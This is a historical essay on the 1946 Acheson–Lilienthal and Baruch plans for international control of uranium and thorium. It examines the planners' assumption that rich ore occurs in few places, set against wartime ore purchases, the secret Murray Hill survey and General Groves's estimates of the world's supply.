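# The uranium scarcity assumption behind the 1946 plan for international control of raw materials

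## What did the 1946 plan propose to do with uranium and thorium?

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, the two raw materials of atomic energy. No nation could then lawfully mine the ore, the first step towards an atomic bomb. The planners knew that rock all over the world contains small amounts of both elements, but they believed that deposits rich enough to use occur in few places. The proposal rested partly on this belief, the concentration assumption. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s prospectors had shown uranium ore to be more plentiful than governments had believed. Concentration matters again because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would control it through specialised chips, which only a few firms in a few places can make today.

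### Who wrote the plan

The American government committed itself to international control before it had a plan. In November 1945 it joined Britain and Canada in declaring that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to negotiate, and the American delegate would need a proposal. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to prepare one. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

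Acheson's committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three company executives: Chester Barnard from the telephone industry, Charles Thomas from chemicals and Harry Winne from electrical engineering. They worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks, toured the atomic plants and questioned scientists, engineers and geologists.

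The result was Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, soon known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Summerscales names Oppenheimer as its primary author. It is dated 16 March 1946 and was published on 28 March, according to a press notice reprinted in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The consultants offered it as a starting point and warned that some of the facts behind it had been withheld for security reasons; the American and British estimates of the world's ore were secret at the time.

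President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to speak for the United States at the UN. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority and called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan". He added fixed punishments for violators and demanded that no great power be able to veto them. The consultants had written of owning or leasing deposits, but Baruch spoke more loosely of bringing supplies under the authority's "dominion".

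The dates below mostly follow Wu (1972), *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for the United States Congress. The dates of the two earliest proposals come from Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Wu gets two dates wrong. She puts the Commission's first report in December 1947, a year too late, and the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, the day Truman announced it.

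| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1944 | The United States and Britain found the Combined Development Trust to buy and survey uranium and thorium ores in secret |
| July 1944 | The physicist Niels Bohr proposes international control |
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, scientific advisers to the government, make a similar proposal |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima |
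| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for a UN commission on atomic energy |
| 27 December 1945 | The Soviet Union agrees to the commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission |
| 28 March 1946 | The Department of State publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan |
| 19 June 1946 | The Soviet Union presents its own plan, which puts the abolition of atomic weapons before control |
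| December 1946 | The Commission sends its first report to the Security Council |
| May 1948 | The Commission's third report admits a stalemate |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1949 | The negotiations end without agreement |

### From ore to bomb

When a neutron, a particle without electric charge, strikes the nucleus of a very heavy atom, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons. If on average at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, a chain reaction continues. A reactor keeps the reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow until the material blows apart.

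The Acheson–Lilienthal Report counted perhaps a dozen kinds of nucleus known in 1946 to undergo fission, but uranium was the only natural substance that could maintain a chain reaction. The consultants expected this to last because it followed from the structure of nuclei. Only the heaviest nuclei carry enough electric charge to split easily, and only the most highly charged of those respond to neutrons strongly enough to sustain the reaction. The UN Commission repeated the finding in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946), and a document in the Department of State's diplomatic papers for 1950 reported no discovery that pointed to any raw material besides uranium and thorium. The consultants did misjudge fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. They thought it out of reach for the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded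 a fusion device in 1952. Such a weapon still depended on uranium, however, because it needs a fission explosion to set it off.

Thorium had a smaller part in the plan because it cannot maintain a chain reaction by itself, or with any natural material except uranium. But with a fairly large stock of uranium to start the reaction, neutrons can turn thorium into a new bomb material. The consultants reasoned that perfect control of uranium would therefore be enough. They included thorium because it would make any loss of uranium from the system more dangerous. The two elements also occur together in some deposits, which made joint control convenient.

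The Acheson–Lilienthal Report listed the prospecting, mining and refining of uranium among the activities too dangerous to leave to nations, because a bomb can use either enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are made from mined uranium. The ore is useless as a weapon without further processing. A refinery must first reduce it to a metal or a salt. Over 99 per cent of this natural uranium is uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that splits readily. An enrichment plant, such as those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, can then raise the share of uranium-235, or a reactor, such as those at Hanford in Washington State, can turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which a chemical plant separates.

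### Words for counting ore

Ore grade is the share of the wanted material in the rock. Mining companies usually give uranium grades as the percentage of uranium oxide (U3O8) by weight, and about 85 per cent of the oxide's weight is uranium. A tonne of ore with a grade of 0.2 per cent therefore holds 2 kilograms of oxide, or 1.7 kilograms of uranium. The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which supplied the Manhattan Project, had much richer ore. Summerscales gives its typical ore as 65 per cent uranium, the richest in the world.

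Reserves are known deposits that miners can work at a stated price with existing methods. Resources include reserves, plus material that is undiscovered or is known but too costly to mine now. *A Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals*, a US government publication, counts as a resource any concentration that could be extracted at a profit now or might be later. Reserve figures therefore depend on prices, methods and how much exploration has been done, and they can rise even as mining continues. World copper reserves, for example, were about 280 million tons in 1970, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025). Mines have since produced about 697 million tons, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tons.

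By-product uranium comes from rock that a company mines for something else, such as gold or phosphate. The rock may contain far too little uranium to be worth mining for that alone, but sales of the main product pay for the mining.

### What the Authority would do

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a new body, the Atomic Development Authority, whose first purpose would be to bring the world's uranium and thorium under its complete control. The Authority would own the deposits, or hold them under effective leases, wherever the two metals occurred "in useful quantities". The chapter on the Authority's functions did not define that phrase by grade or tonnage, so which deposits qualified would have changed with prices and extraction methods, as reserves do.

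The international authority would begin by surveying the world for uranium and thorium, and would continue the survey indefinitely. Its geologists and mining engineers would need to enter many countries. The consultants hoped they would need less access as they ruled out areas, but the plan kept the right to return to any region when knowledge changed. The same teams would look for secret mines. The consultants argued that an organisation that knew more about uranium geology than any government would know better than any inspectorate where to look.

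The Authority would do all mining of uranium and thorium. It would also run the refineries, hold the stockpiles, supply the few commercial users of the two metals, and sell vanadium, radium and other by-products of the same ore. Its researchers would keep looking for ways to recover uranium and thorium from materials containing little of either. Each new method would add to the Authority's work by turning poor rock into a useful deposit that somebody had to own or watch.

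The Authority would still own the uranium and thorium after they left the refinery. It would run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and would lease their product to nations for research and power in a "denatured" form, mixed with other isotopes so that it could not readily be made into a bomb. People began to doubt denaturing at once. Within two weeks of publication the Department of State was answering public questions about it, and Baruch told the UN that the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure. If denaturing gave less protection, the plan had to depend more on controlling ore and the dangerous plants.

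A government could seize any stockpiles on its soil, and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report accepted that the Authority could not defend its property by force against the host country. The report proposed spreading plants and stocks among nations, so that if one nation seized its share, others would have similar facilities within reach. It estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war.

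The consultants asked how the Authority should compensate the owners of deposits, and which mines it should work when the world did not need the output of all of them. They allowed that it might leave some types of deposit in the ground because their output would be hard to audit. They left all of these questions to the negotiators of a charter. Acheson's committee was more definite about the order in which authority would be transferred, starting with raw materials, then the production plants, and finally the explosives.

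### Why the consultants preferred ownership

The consultants first considered a system in which nations would promise to make no bombs, keep their own mines and reactors, and admit international inspectors. After studying it, they concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

One reason was that peaceful and military production share many of the same steps. An inspector at a national uranium mine would see the same shafts and ore whether the government wanted electricity or weapons, and would have to follow the material onward to learn which. That takes many inspectors. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report cites an estimate of 300 for a single nationally operated diffusion plant, one type of enrichment plant. They would have to check individual employees as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take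 such a job, and expected Americans to resent the prying as much as anybody else.

Another obstacle was that inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they inspected, and could not look for a process they had never heard of. But the consultants considered rivalry between nations the most serious obstacle. As long as nations ran their own atomic industries, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a motive to cheat first. Ownership by one international body would remove the competition for ore and give the staff something to build, which might attract better scientists than police work could.

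The plan would also change what counted as a violation. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be illegal, whatever its operator intended to do with the ore. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report compares the opening of such a mine to a "red light" that other governments could act on without waiting for proof that the uranium was going into weapons. Mining is the first step in the long process of making a bomb, so the warning would come early.

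The plan still included some inspection. If the Authority suspected a secret operation in a place it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access. The consultants disliked systematic inspection but made one large exception, for raw materials. They hoped that firm control of ore and of the bomb materials made from it would make elaborate inspection unnecessary elsewhere. A failure to control ore at the mines would therefore have weakened the case for light inspection of other activities.

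Legally, a rule can make every unauthorised mine a violation however many deposits the world has. But the rule gives warning only if someone notices the mine, and finding unauthorised mines takes more work when there are more places where a government could dig. The consultants thought this work was manageable because geologists had apparently told them that rich ore forms only under very special conditions.

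## What exactly did the planners assume about geology?

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sets out the concentration assumption in two sentences at the end of a chapter that is mostly about physics. The chapter opens by saying that protecting the world against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly harder if the energy might soon come from clay, iron or another common material. The consultants dismissed this because only uranium could maintain a chain reaction. They then used geology to narrow the problem further. They wrote that uranium and thorium occur throughout the world "with relative abundance" and that people would clearly discover many more sources. But "it is apparently the view of the authorities" that high concentrations occur "only under very special geologic conditions". This "would seem to mean" that the areas to survey, enter and eventually control were "relatively limited".

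### Common elements, uncommon ore

The consultants expected many more uranium finds, with the rich ones confined to places that had the right geology. Accounts of the plan sometimes say instead that the planners thought uranium rare. Summerscales, for example, writes that people at the time thought uranium ore "a rare and therefore potentially controllable resource". That is defensible if "ore" means only very rich rock, but a reader could easily conclude that the planners thought the element itself scarce, or expected few new finds. The consultants rejected both ideas in the sentence that states their assumption. Summerscales comes closer to their view in a photograph caption, writing that only a few known sources, such as Shinkolobwe and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, yielded uranium good enough for weapons. But the caption covers only the deposits known in 1946, and the consultants were also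 predicting where rich ones would be found.

An element can be common but have few rich ores, because most of it is spread thinly through ordinary rock. If a rock contained 10 grams of uranium per tonne, a mine would have to process 100,000 tonnes to obtain one tonne of uranium, even if it recovered every gram. About 1.5 tonnes of typical Shinkolobwe ore would contain the same amount, at the grade Summerscales gives.

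Other passages confirm that the consultants were not counting on scarcity. They quoted a panel of scientists who had studied whether reactors could supply heat and power on the scale of the world's consumption at the time. The panel saw "no significant limitations" in the availability or cost of the materials. The consultants called the panel's conclusions balanced and restrained, and Oppenheimer was one of its four members. They also accepted that the American monopoly of atomic weapons would not last, and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. They would have had less reason to expect this if they had thought other countries could not find enough ore.

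### Five premises and a missing one

The conclusion that the areas were limited draws on five premises, which the consultants supported very unevenly.

| Premise | Support that the consultants gave | How it narrows the task |
|---|---|---|
| Only uranium, among natural materials, can maintain a chain reaction | Their own study of nuclear physics, with help from the qualified members of the group | The Authority can ignore deposits of almost every other element |
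| Thorium is dangerous only in combination with uranium | The same study | Control of uranium does most of the work, and control of thorium covers for mistakes |
| Rich ore forms only under special geological conditions | The apparent view of unnamed authorities | Surveyors can rule out regions that lack those conditions |
| Uranium and thorium have little commercial use at present | None | Few existing mines, owners and customers need attention |
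| The arrangement need hold only for "the next decade or two" | Their judgement that a scheme with a longer horizon had little hope | The Authority can leave aside materials that might become usable later |

The premises about physics only shorten the list of elements to watch. If rich uranium ore were as widespread as iron ore, a bomb programme would still have to start with uranium, but the Authority would have to control mining almost everywhere. The case for controlling only a few places therefore depends mainly on geology.

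The consultants did not explain how the small commercial market helped. Presumably it meant that the Authority would have few businesses to take over, and that a government with a uranium mine would have few innocent explanations for it. They wrote "at present" because the plan was meant to encourage atomic power, which would increase the demand for uranium. But the Authority would do all the mining, so growing demand would not have given nations a lawful reason to open their own mines.

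The consultants attached the time limit to their choice of elements. They argued that a control scheme had little hope unless it dealt with the immediate future and could adapt to change, and that a system covering only uranium and thorium met both conditions. If another material later became usable, they thought it would be far easier to add it to a working system than to set up the first one. Their claim about rich ore, in the next paragraph, has no date. It seems fair to apply the same limit to it, since the consultants were trying to design a scheme for the near future. On that reading, the concentration assumption had to hold until some point between 1956 and 1966, and later discoveries would not count against it.

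The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a government could not make a bomb from poor ore. Mining companies leave poor ore in the ground because they would lose money on it, but a government that wanted a bomb might accept the loss. The consultants wrote of "high concentrations" in the chapter on physics and of "rich sources" when they discussed rivalry between nations, and they gave the Authority every deposit that held "useful quantities". They gave no ore grade for any of these phrases. The concentration assumption limits the Authority's task only if all three phrases describe roughly the same deposits. If poor ore is useful too, the Authority must control more places than those with special geology.

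Even if only rich ore mattered, the Authority could have to survey much larger areas than it would control. A country might have a single rich deposit, but the Authority would have to search the whole country for it unless geologists could tell in advance where the special conditions occurred. The consultants hoped existing knowledge would let geologists do this, yet they also described the survey as worldwide. In their final section, they listed making the survey "reliable and not prohibitively difficult" among the major technical problems.

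### The comparison with oil

The consultants used the assumption again in a later chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, on rivalry, to explain why the concentration of deposits was a danger. They wrote that rich sources of uranium and thorium occur in relatively few places "as compared, for example, with oil". Countries without rich ore would depend on those that had it, and each country would want to secure deposits before the others did. The consultants thought this competition could easily create "intolerable tensions" between nations.

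The consultants had already mentioned oil in their opening section, but there they were comparing how strongly nations wanted oil and the raw materials of atomic energy. Nations were already competing intensely for the atomic materials, which might be valuable in peacetime and were critical in war. The consultants judged the resulting pressures far more powerful than those behind the existing rivalry over oil.

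The scarcity assumption made international ownership look both practicable, because there would be few places to own, and necessary, because nations would otherwise compete for those places. If rich ore were common, control would be harder for the Authority, but nations would also have less reason to fight over any one deposit. The consultants made the same argument about plutonium-producing reactors, which nations could build in many places and would suspect each other of misusing, so the case for international ownership did not rest on ore alone.

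The comparison is weak evidence about geology. The consultants did not count uranium deposits or oilfields, and even if uranium occurred in fewer places than oil, there could still be too many for an international body to watch.

The consultants' wording also became firmer between the two chapters. In the first, the claim was "apparently the view of the authorities", and in the second it was "the fact that rich sources of such materials occur in a relatively few places". A few paragraphs later, they said that, given "existing knowledge" about uranium deposits, exclusive international ownership would reduce the problem of detecting secret mining to "quite manageable proportions". They offered no new geological evidence in between. About the Authority's surveys they were more cautious again, writing only that the known geology "may" allow limits on access from the start.

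The consultants treated the physics differently from the geology. Some people in 1946 doubted that anybody knew enough about atomic energy to make policy. This doubt appeared in the preamble to a bill then before Congress, and newspapers or others had reported that a high official predicted atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay. The consultants answered with a chapter arguing that existing knowledge was adequate. In it they listed what "we know", including uranium's unique role and the vast industrial effort that a bomb requires, but not the claim that rich ore is confined to a few places.

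### How much depended on control of ore

The consultants called it "a valid hope" that control of ore and bomb materials would make elaborate inspection unnecessary elsewhere. But in the chapter on the Authority's functions in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote that the final decision would have to wait for experience during the transition to international control. They added that the Authority would have a better chance of avoiding the more burdensome inspections if it gained control of raw materials quickly.

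The consultants called control of raw materials an "essential prerequisite for all further progress". They suggested that the charter might require the Authority to certify that it had the raw materials under satisfactory control before it took on certain other functions. A slow or unreliable survey could therefore have delayed those functions, and the more places the survey had to cover, the longer certification would probably have taken.

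But the consultants did not think that control at the mine would be enough. The technical committee that advised them on inspection had convinced them that every stage between ore and weapon needed some control. The consultants also argued that a secret programme large enough to be a threat would involve so many difficult undertakings that nobody could hide them all. An undetected mine would have been a serious failure, but other governments would still have had a chance to notice the plants that processed its ore.

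### Allowing for error

The consultants expected their knowledge to change, and made flexibility one of their six criteria for a workable plan. They provided for continuous surveys, renewed access and research on poor ores. They also wanted the Authority to be the first to know if another element became dangerous, so that governments could extend the controls to it. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence.

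These provisions would probably have revealed a mistake about geology, but they would have done less to help the Authority cope with it. If the surveys had kept finding usable ore in new regions, the Authority would have had to hire more geologists, own or watch more mines, and persuade more governments to accept a permanent foreign presence. The consultants had hoped that the need for access would shrink. They were therefore better prepared for new discoveries within the expected areas than for evidence that those areas were much larger than they had thought.

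### Which geologists advised the board?

The consultants did not name the geologists behind the assumption. In the introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they called the experts they had questioned "authorities", so "the view of the authorities" probably refers to what the geologists among those experts told them.

Barnard and colleagues were more open about their other advisers. They listed ten members of the technical committee on inspection, including the physicists Luis Alvarez and Philip Morrison. They also named the four scientists on the panel that studied peaceful uses and several people that panel consulted. None of the five consultants was a geologist, and their account of touring the atomic plants mentions no visit to a mine.

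It is also unclear what evidence the geologists showed them. The consultants said they had "unlimited access" to the facts involved in their assignment, and General Groves held secret figures on the world's ore. But they withheld some facts from the published text, which gave no tonnages, grades or list of deposits to support the geological claim. They urged political leaders to test their scientific conclusions with the help of experts. Readers in 1946 could do this for the basic physics, which scientists around the world already knew, but they had no names or estimates to test the geology against.

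## How much uranium did governments think there was?

The American and British governments had no single figure for the world's uranium when the consultants began work in early 1946. They knew how much the Manhattan Project had bought, and from where. They also had a secret survey of deposits in more than twenty countries, and rough percentages for how the known ore was divided among nations. By those percentages, the two governments and their partners controlled nearly all current output, but only about a third of the large, low-grade deposits that a country might mine if it ignored the cost.

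### The ore that the Manhattan Project bought

Three places supplied the Manhattan Project's uranium. *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth, 1997) takes its quantities and payments from the Army's official history. The table converts the quantities from pounds to tonnes.

| Source | Uranium oxide (tonnes) | Share of total | Average price per kilogram |
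|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkolobwe mine, Belgian Congo | 6,335 | 74% | $3.06 |
| Colorado Plateau, United States | 1,224 | 14% | $1.69 |
| Eldorado mine, Canada | 1,031 | 12% | $4.93 |
| Total | 8,590 | 100% | $3.09 |

The total contained about 7,300 tonnes of uranium. The National Park Service, citing the same Army history, puts the Congo's share at about two-thirds, but by Chenoweth's figures it was nearly three-quarters. The payments he lists add up to $26.5 million, although the printed total is $26.1 million.

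The Colorado Plateau, which extends from Colorado into Utah, Arizona and New Mexico, supplied by-product uranium. Companies mined its ore for radium from about 1910 to 1926 and, from 1936, for vanadium, a metal used in armaments. The Army got most of its plateau uranium from tailings, the waste left by the vanadium mills. The tailings were low-grade, but they cost less per kilogram of oxide than the very rich Congo ore. That price may leave out the treatment plants the Army paid for, and vanadium buyers had already covered the cost of mining. Even so, by 1945 the project had direct evidence that uranium could be cheap without rich ore if there was demand for another metal in the same rock.

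Deliveries are a poor guide to how much uranium was in the ground. The Army bought some of the Congo ore from existing stockpiles in Africa and on Staten Island in New York. The early programme sought the highest immediate output from the three known sources, according to *Uranium Exploration in the United States*.

In April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) described uranium as "not a widespread element in recoverable amounts". Groves called the same three places the only known sources of even moderate size, and wrote that the Congo deposits were much richer and larger than the others. The United States had secured Congo ore partly to avoid ending the war with North America's known sources practically exhausted. His description is close to the concentration assumption that the consultants published a year later, but he did not give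 the price at which he counted uranium as recoverable.

### The Murray Hill survey

In February 1943 the Army decided to learn as much as it could about the world's uranium and thorium. It gave the work to Union Carbide, already a major contractor at Oak Ridge, which set up a company called the Union Mines Development Corporation. The government repaid the company's costs but allowed it no profit. An Army office in New York, the Murray Hill Area, supervised the work from June 1943, and historians know the survey by that office's name. Union Mines posed as a large international mining company interested in tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium.

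Chenoweth describes four divisions. One searched about 67,000 volumes, more than half of them in foreign languages, and wrote reports on every recorded occurrence of uranium ore. Another sent geologists and mining engineers to more than 20 foreign countries and 36 American states. A research division improved portable Geiger counters and the standard chemical test for uranium. The metallurgists in the fourth division began with carnotite, the uranium and vanadium mineral of the Colorado Plateau, and eventually worked on nearly every known type of uranium ore.

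The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that the survey compiled information on more than fifty countries. If both counts are right, the surveyors probably relied on published descriptions for many countries that no field party visited. A literature search could find only deposits that someone had already recorded.

Most of the fieldwork took place on the Colorado Plateau in the United States. By February 1944 the field office at Grand Junction, Colorado, had 48 geologists and engineers in 11 parties. They prospected and mapped every known exposure of the Salt Wash Member, the rock layer that held most of the plateau's known ore. They studied other layers only around known deposits. In the Chinle Formation, for example, they looked only at Temple Mountain in Utah, where companies had once mined radium.

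The geologists calculated reserves from 3,000 samples cut from outcrops and mines, and from information two companies gave them about a limited number of drill holes. The Vanadium Corporation of America would not let them into its mines because Union Mines had ties to a competitor, so the reserves left out the Vanadium Corporation's properties. Union Mines also recommended areas where drilling might enlarge the reserves, but the Army never approved it.

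In its final report, completed in 1947, Union Mines estimated the plateau's reserves at 4.1 million short tons of ore with an average grade of 0.20 per cent. That ore held about 7,500 tonnes of uranium oxide, nearly as much as the Manhattan Project had bought from all sources. Three-quarters of it was in Colorado, and New Mexico had only about 4 tonnes. Benjamin Webber, the chief field geologist, thought further ore might add about 1,800 tonnes.

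These totals depended heavily on what the geologists counted. They sorted ore into positive, indicated and inferred classes, and left rock below 0.08 per cent out of the main total. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, later put that year's national reserves at only about 2,000 tonnes of oxide. Chenoweth thinks it used the same survey but left out the inferred ore, which would have cut the estimate by almost three-quarters.

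Chenoweth also reports that the Commission's geologists found the survey extremely thorough, because it had missed very few mineralised outcrops in the Salt Wash. The survey is therefore good evidence about uranium exposed at the surface in that layer, but much weaker evidence about ore at depth or in layers the parties hardly examined.

Government geologists were also testing rock that contained too little uranium for ordinary mining. A USGS list of reports includes an August 1944 survey of black shale in the eastern United States and a November 1944 study of methods for measuring very small percentages of uranium. In January 1945, USGS geologists reported on the Phosphoria formation, a phosphate-bearing rock, in Montana. The government still had to decide whether to count such poor sources as part of the uranium supply.

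### The Combined Development Trust

Groves learned where uranium was from the Murray Hill survey and could buy it through the Combined Development Trust. Roosevelt and Churchill created the Trust in June 1944 to obtain uranium and thorium from outside their own territories. It had a fund of $25 million, half from each government. The fund was almost as large as all the Manhattan Project's payments for uranium, though the two sums may overlap, since the Trust's remit included uranium from the Congo.

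Groves chaired the Trust. The other American members were George Harrison, an insurance executive and aide to the Secretary of War, and Charles Leith, whom Groves called an "eminent geologist". The consultants might have questioned an authority like Leith. The British side consisted of Charles Hambro, a former director of the Bank of England, Frank Lee of the British Treasury and George Bateman, a Canadian with mining experience.

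The most important contract was for uranium ore from the Congo. In September 1944 the American and British governments agreed with Belgium to buy and immediately export a large quantity of it. The agreement also gave the two governments control of the territory's ore, under certain conditions, for a further ten years. In April 1945 Groves expected similar arrangements for thorium. The American Secretary of State had discussed one with the president of Brazil, another with the Netherlands was under consideration, and Britain was to negotiate with the Indian state of Travancore. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed in 1945 to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

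According to the museum, the Manhattan Project also moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to avoid oversight by Congress, and Groves used the money for both the survey and the Trust's purchases.

### What Groves reported in December 1945

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, summarised the Trust's findings for Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, on 3 December 1945. Patterson chaired the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that supervised the Trust. In the first three of the letter's ten points, Groves divided uranium between what he called the "Trust group of nations" and other countries.

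| Uranium counted | Trust group's share | Others' share |
|---|---|---|
| Current output of the countries already producing | 97% | 3%, in countries he did not name |
| Large deposits of lower grade, capable of early commercial development | 60%, in South Africa | 40%, in Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35%, in the United States and India | 65%, in Russia and Argentina |

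Groves did not define the Trust group, but it must have included countries that had only signed contracts, because the United States and the British Empire could not have reached 97 per cent of output without the Congo. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History misreports the 97 per cent as a share of the world's uranium ore. It was a share of output, so large deposits in a country with no working mine did not count towards it.

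Groves's fourth point was that only Russia, and possibly Sweden, had both the ore and the industry to challenge the Trust group in the near future. He judged Russia's uranium "far inferior" and thought Russia probably could not use it without completely disregarding production costs. Looking ten or more years ahead, he saw Argentina and Brazil as possible rivals too, but considered the necessary industrial growth improbable.

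In his fifth point, Groves wrote that new discoveries were, on geological grounds, "not improbable" in unexplored parts of the world, such as China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa (now Angola). He was still confident that the Trust group would keep its lead, partly because these countries lacked industry and technical skill.

He gave thorium only one sentence, stating that the Trust group controlled about 65 per cent of the world supply, in India and Brazil. He therefore counted Brazil as part of the group for thorium, although he had earlier treated it as a distant rival in uranium. A purchase agreement could give the United States and Britain first claim on a country's ore without making that country a lasting partner.

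The remaining points included the assumption that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and the judgment that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control of the world's supply. All the figures were rough approximations, meant to show the general order of magnitude, and would change as information improved. Patterson was to keep them secret.

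### How the monopoly shrank

The Trust group's share fell from 97 per cent to 60 and then to 35 as Groves counted poorer ore. He measured output for one figure and deposits for the other two, so the three do not form a single series. The two groups of deposits also do not seem to overlap, because South Africa and Sweden are not listed among the countries with the most expensive deposits, even though someone who ignored cost could mine their ore too.

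Groves gave no tonnages, so the Trust group's share of all uranium cannot be calculated from the letter. Whatever the tonnages, its share of the two classes of large, lower-grade deposits taken together lay between 35 and 60 per cent. It was 47.5 per cent if both classes held the same amount of uranium, and 37.5 per cent if the expensive deposits held nine times as much as the others. The rich ore at Shinkolobwe and elsewhere would raise the group's overall share, but the letter doesn't contain enough information to calculate by how much.

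These percentages can mislead about whether a government could build a bomb, because a government might mine poor ore at a loss. The United States had similarly paid for Oak Ridge and Hanford when no other buyer wanted their products. Groves wrote that Russia might get its uranium by disregarding costs. He discounted Russian ore for that reason, although Russia's willingness to ignore cost would also have been cause for worry.

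Groves wanted to know how much ore the United States and its partners could keep from others, but the Atomic Development Authority would have needed to know how many places it had to control. His letter was more encouraging on that second question. Together with the three sources he had named in April, it put the large deposits in only eight countries or colonies: the Belgian Congo, Canada, the United States, South Africa, Sweden, India, Russia and Argentina. This agrees with the consultants' claim that the areas to control were limited, even with poor ore included. But several of the eight were among the largest countries in the world, and the letter does not give the number of separate deposits in each.

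Groves's statement that complete control was impossible was also about a different scheme, the Trust's purchases of ore. He had shown that these could not secure all the uranium, since the Trust could buy only from governments willing to sell and Russia was not going to sell to it. The Authority would have been backed by a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed, and Groves had not considered whether such an agreement could achieve complete control.

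### The minimum stock

Groves did not expect a country with less than 100 tons to have a practicable project. This assumption affected the whole assessment, because a lower minimum would have made more countries and small deposits a concern. Groves called the figure sound "under present knowledge" and offered no calculation.

One hundred tonnes of uranium was a small amount by the standards of the Manhattan Project, which had bought more than seventy times as much. At the average grade of the Colorado Plateau reserves, 0.20 per cent oxide, a mine would need about 59,000 tonnes of ore to supply that much, if the mill recovered all the uranium. That is less than 2 per cent of those reserves. Less than 200 tonnes of typical Shinkolobwe ore would be enough.

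Groves's percentages for poorer ore counted only large deposits. A country without one could still have found 100 tons, perhaps by working several small deposits. His figures were therefore a better guide to which countries could support a large atomic industry than to which could start a small one.

### Other estimates of the time

Analysts without access to the secret figures had to use published mining statistics. One such analysis, written soon after the war, found substantial concentrated deposits in only four places: the Great Bear Lake region of Canada, the Belgian Congo, Colorado and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. It listed smaller but fairly extensive deposits in Madagascar, India and Russian Turkestan. It did not list South Africa or Sweden, which held all the large deposits that Groves considered suitable for early development. Someone who relied on open sources would therefore have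 had even more reason than Groves to think that useful uranium was confined to a few places.

The same analysis estimated that Canada's reserves were considerably greater than the Congo's. Belgian and Canadian producers had agreed in 1939 to divide the market 60 to 40, and the analyst thought this ratio reflected what people then believed about each side's reserves and capacity. Groves, by contrast, had told Stimson that the Congo deposits greatly exceeded all others. The Manhattan Project bought about six times as much uranium from the Congo as from Canada, which fits his view but does not prove it, since some of the Congo ore came from stockpiles. Informed people disagreed about which of the two best-known deposits was larger, so their figures for places like Argentina deserve even less confidence.

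British officials also had trouble settling on an estimate. In a survey written after the exposure of Soviet spying in Canada, they reported that new information from Britain's Directorate of Atomic Energy had greatly changed their figures for uranium reserves in various parts of the world. They also wrote that they did not know how far a uranium shortage would limit Soviet bomb production. Groves had warned Patterson that estimates would keep changing, and within a few years the British figures had changed a good deal.

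### Who could see the figures

Groves wanted to keep his percentages from other countries and from citizens of the Trust nations "who might be tempted to profit by the information". Secrecy had been just as strict during the war. The Secretary of War and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, delivered reports on the bomb project to Roosevelt in person. The reports then went back to Groves, who kept the only set.

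The surveyors worked under similar rules. Union Mines geologists could not write the word "uranium" even in reports that the Army classified as secret, so they used codes such as "SOQ" for uranium oxide and "S-37" for uranium minerals. The Army officer who bought uranium in Grand Junction had an office two blocks from the survey's field office, but Chenoweth reports that he did not learn what the survey office did until after the war.

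Groves sat on Acheson's committee, so at least one person who reviewed the consultants' draft had seen the percentages. The public and most of the scientists who debated the plan had not. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, espionage gave Stalin some of the information that the survey and the Trust had gathered. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent.

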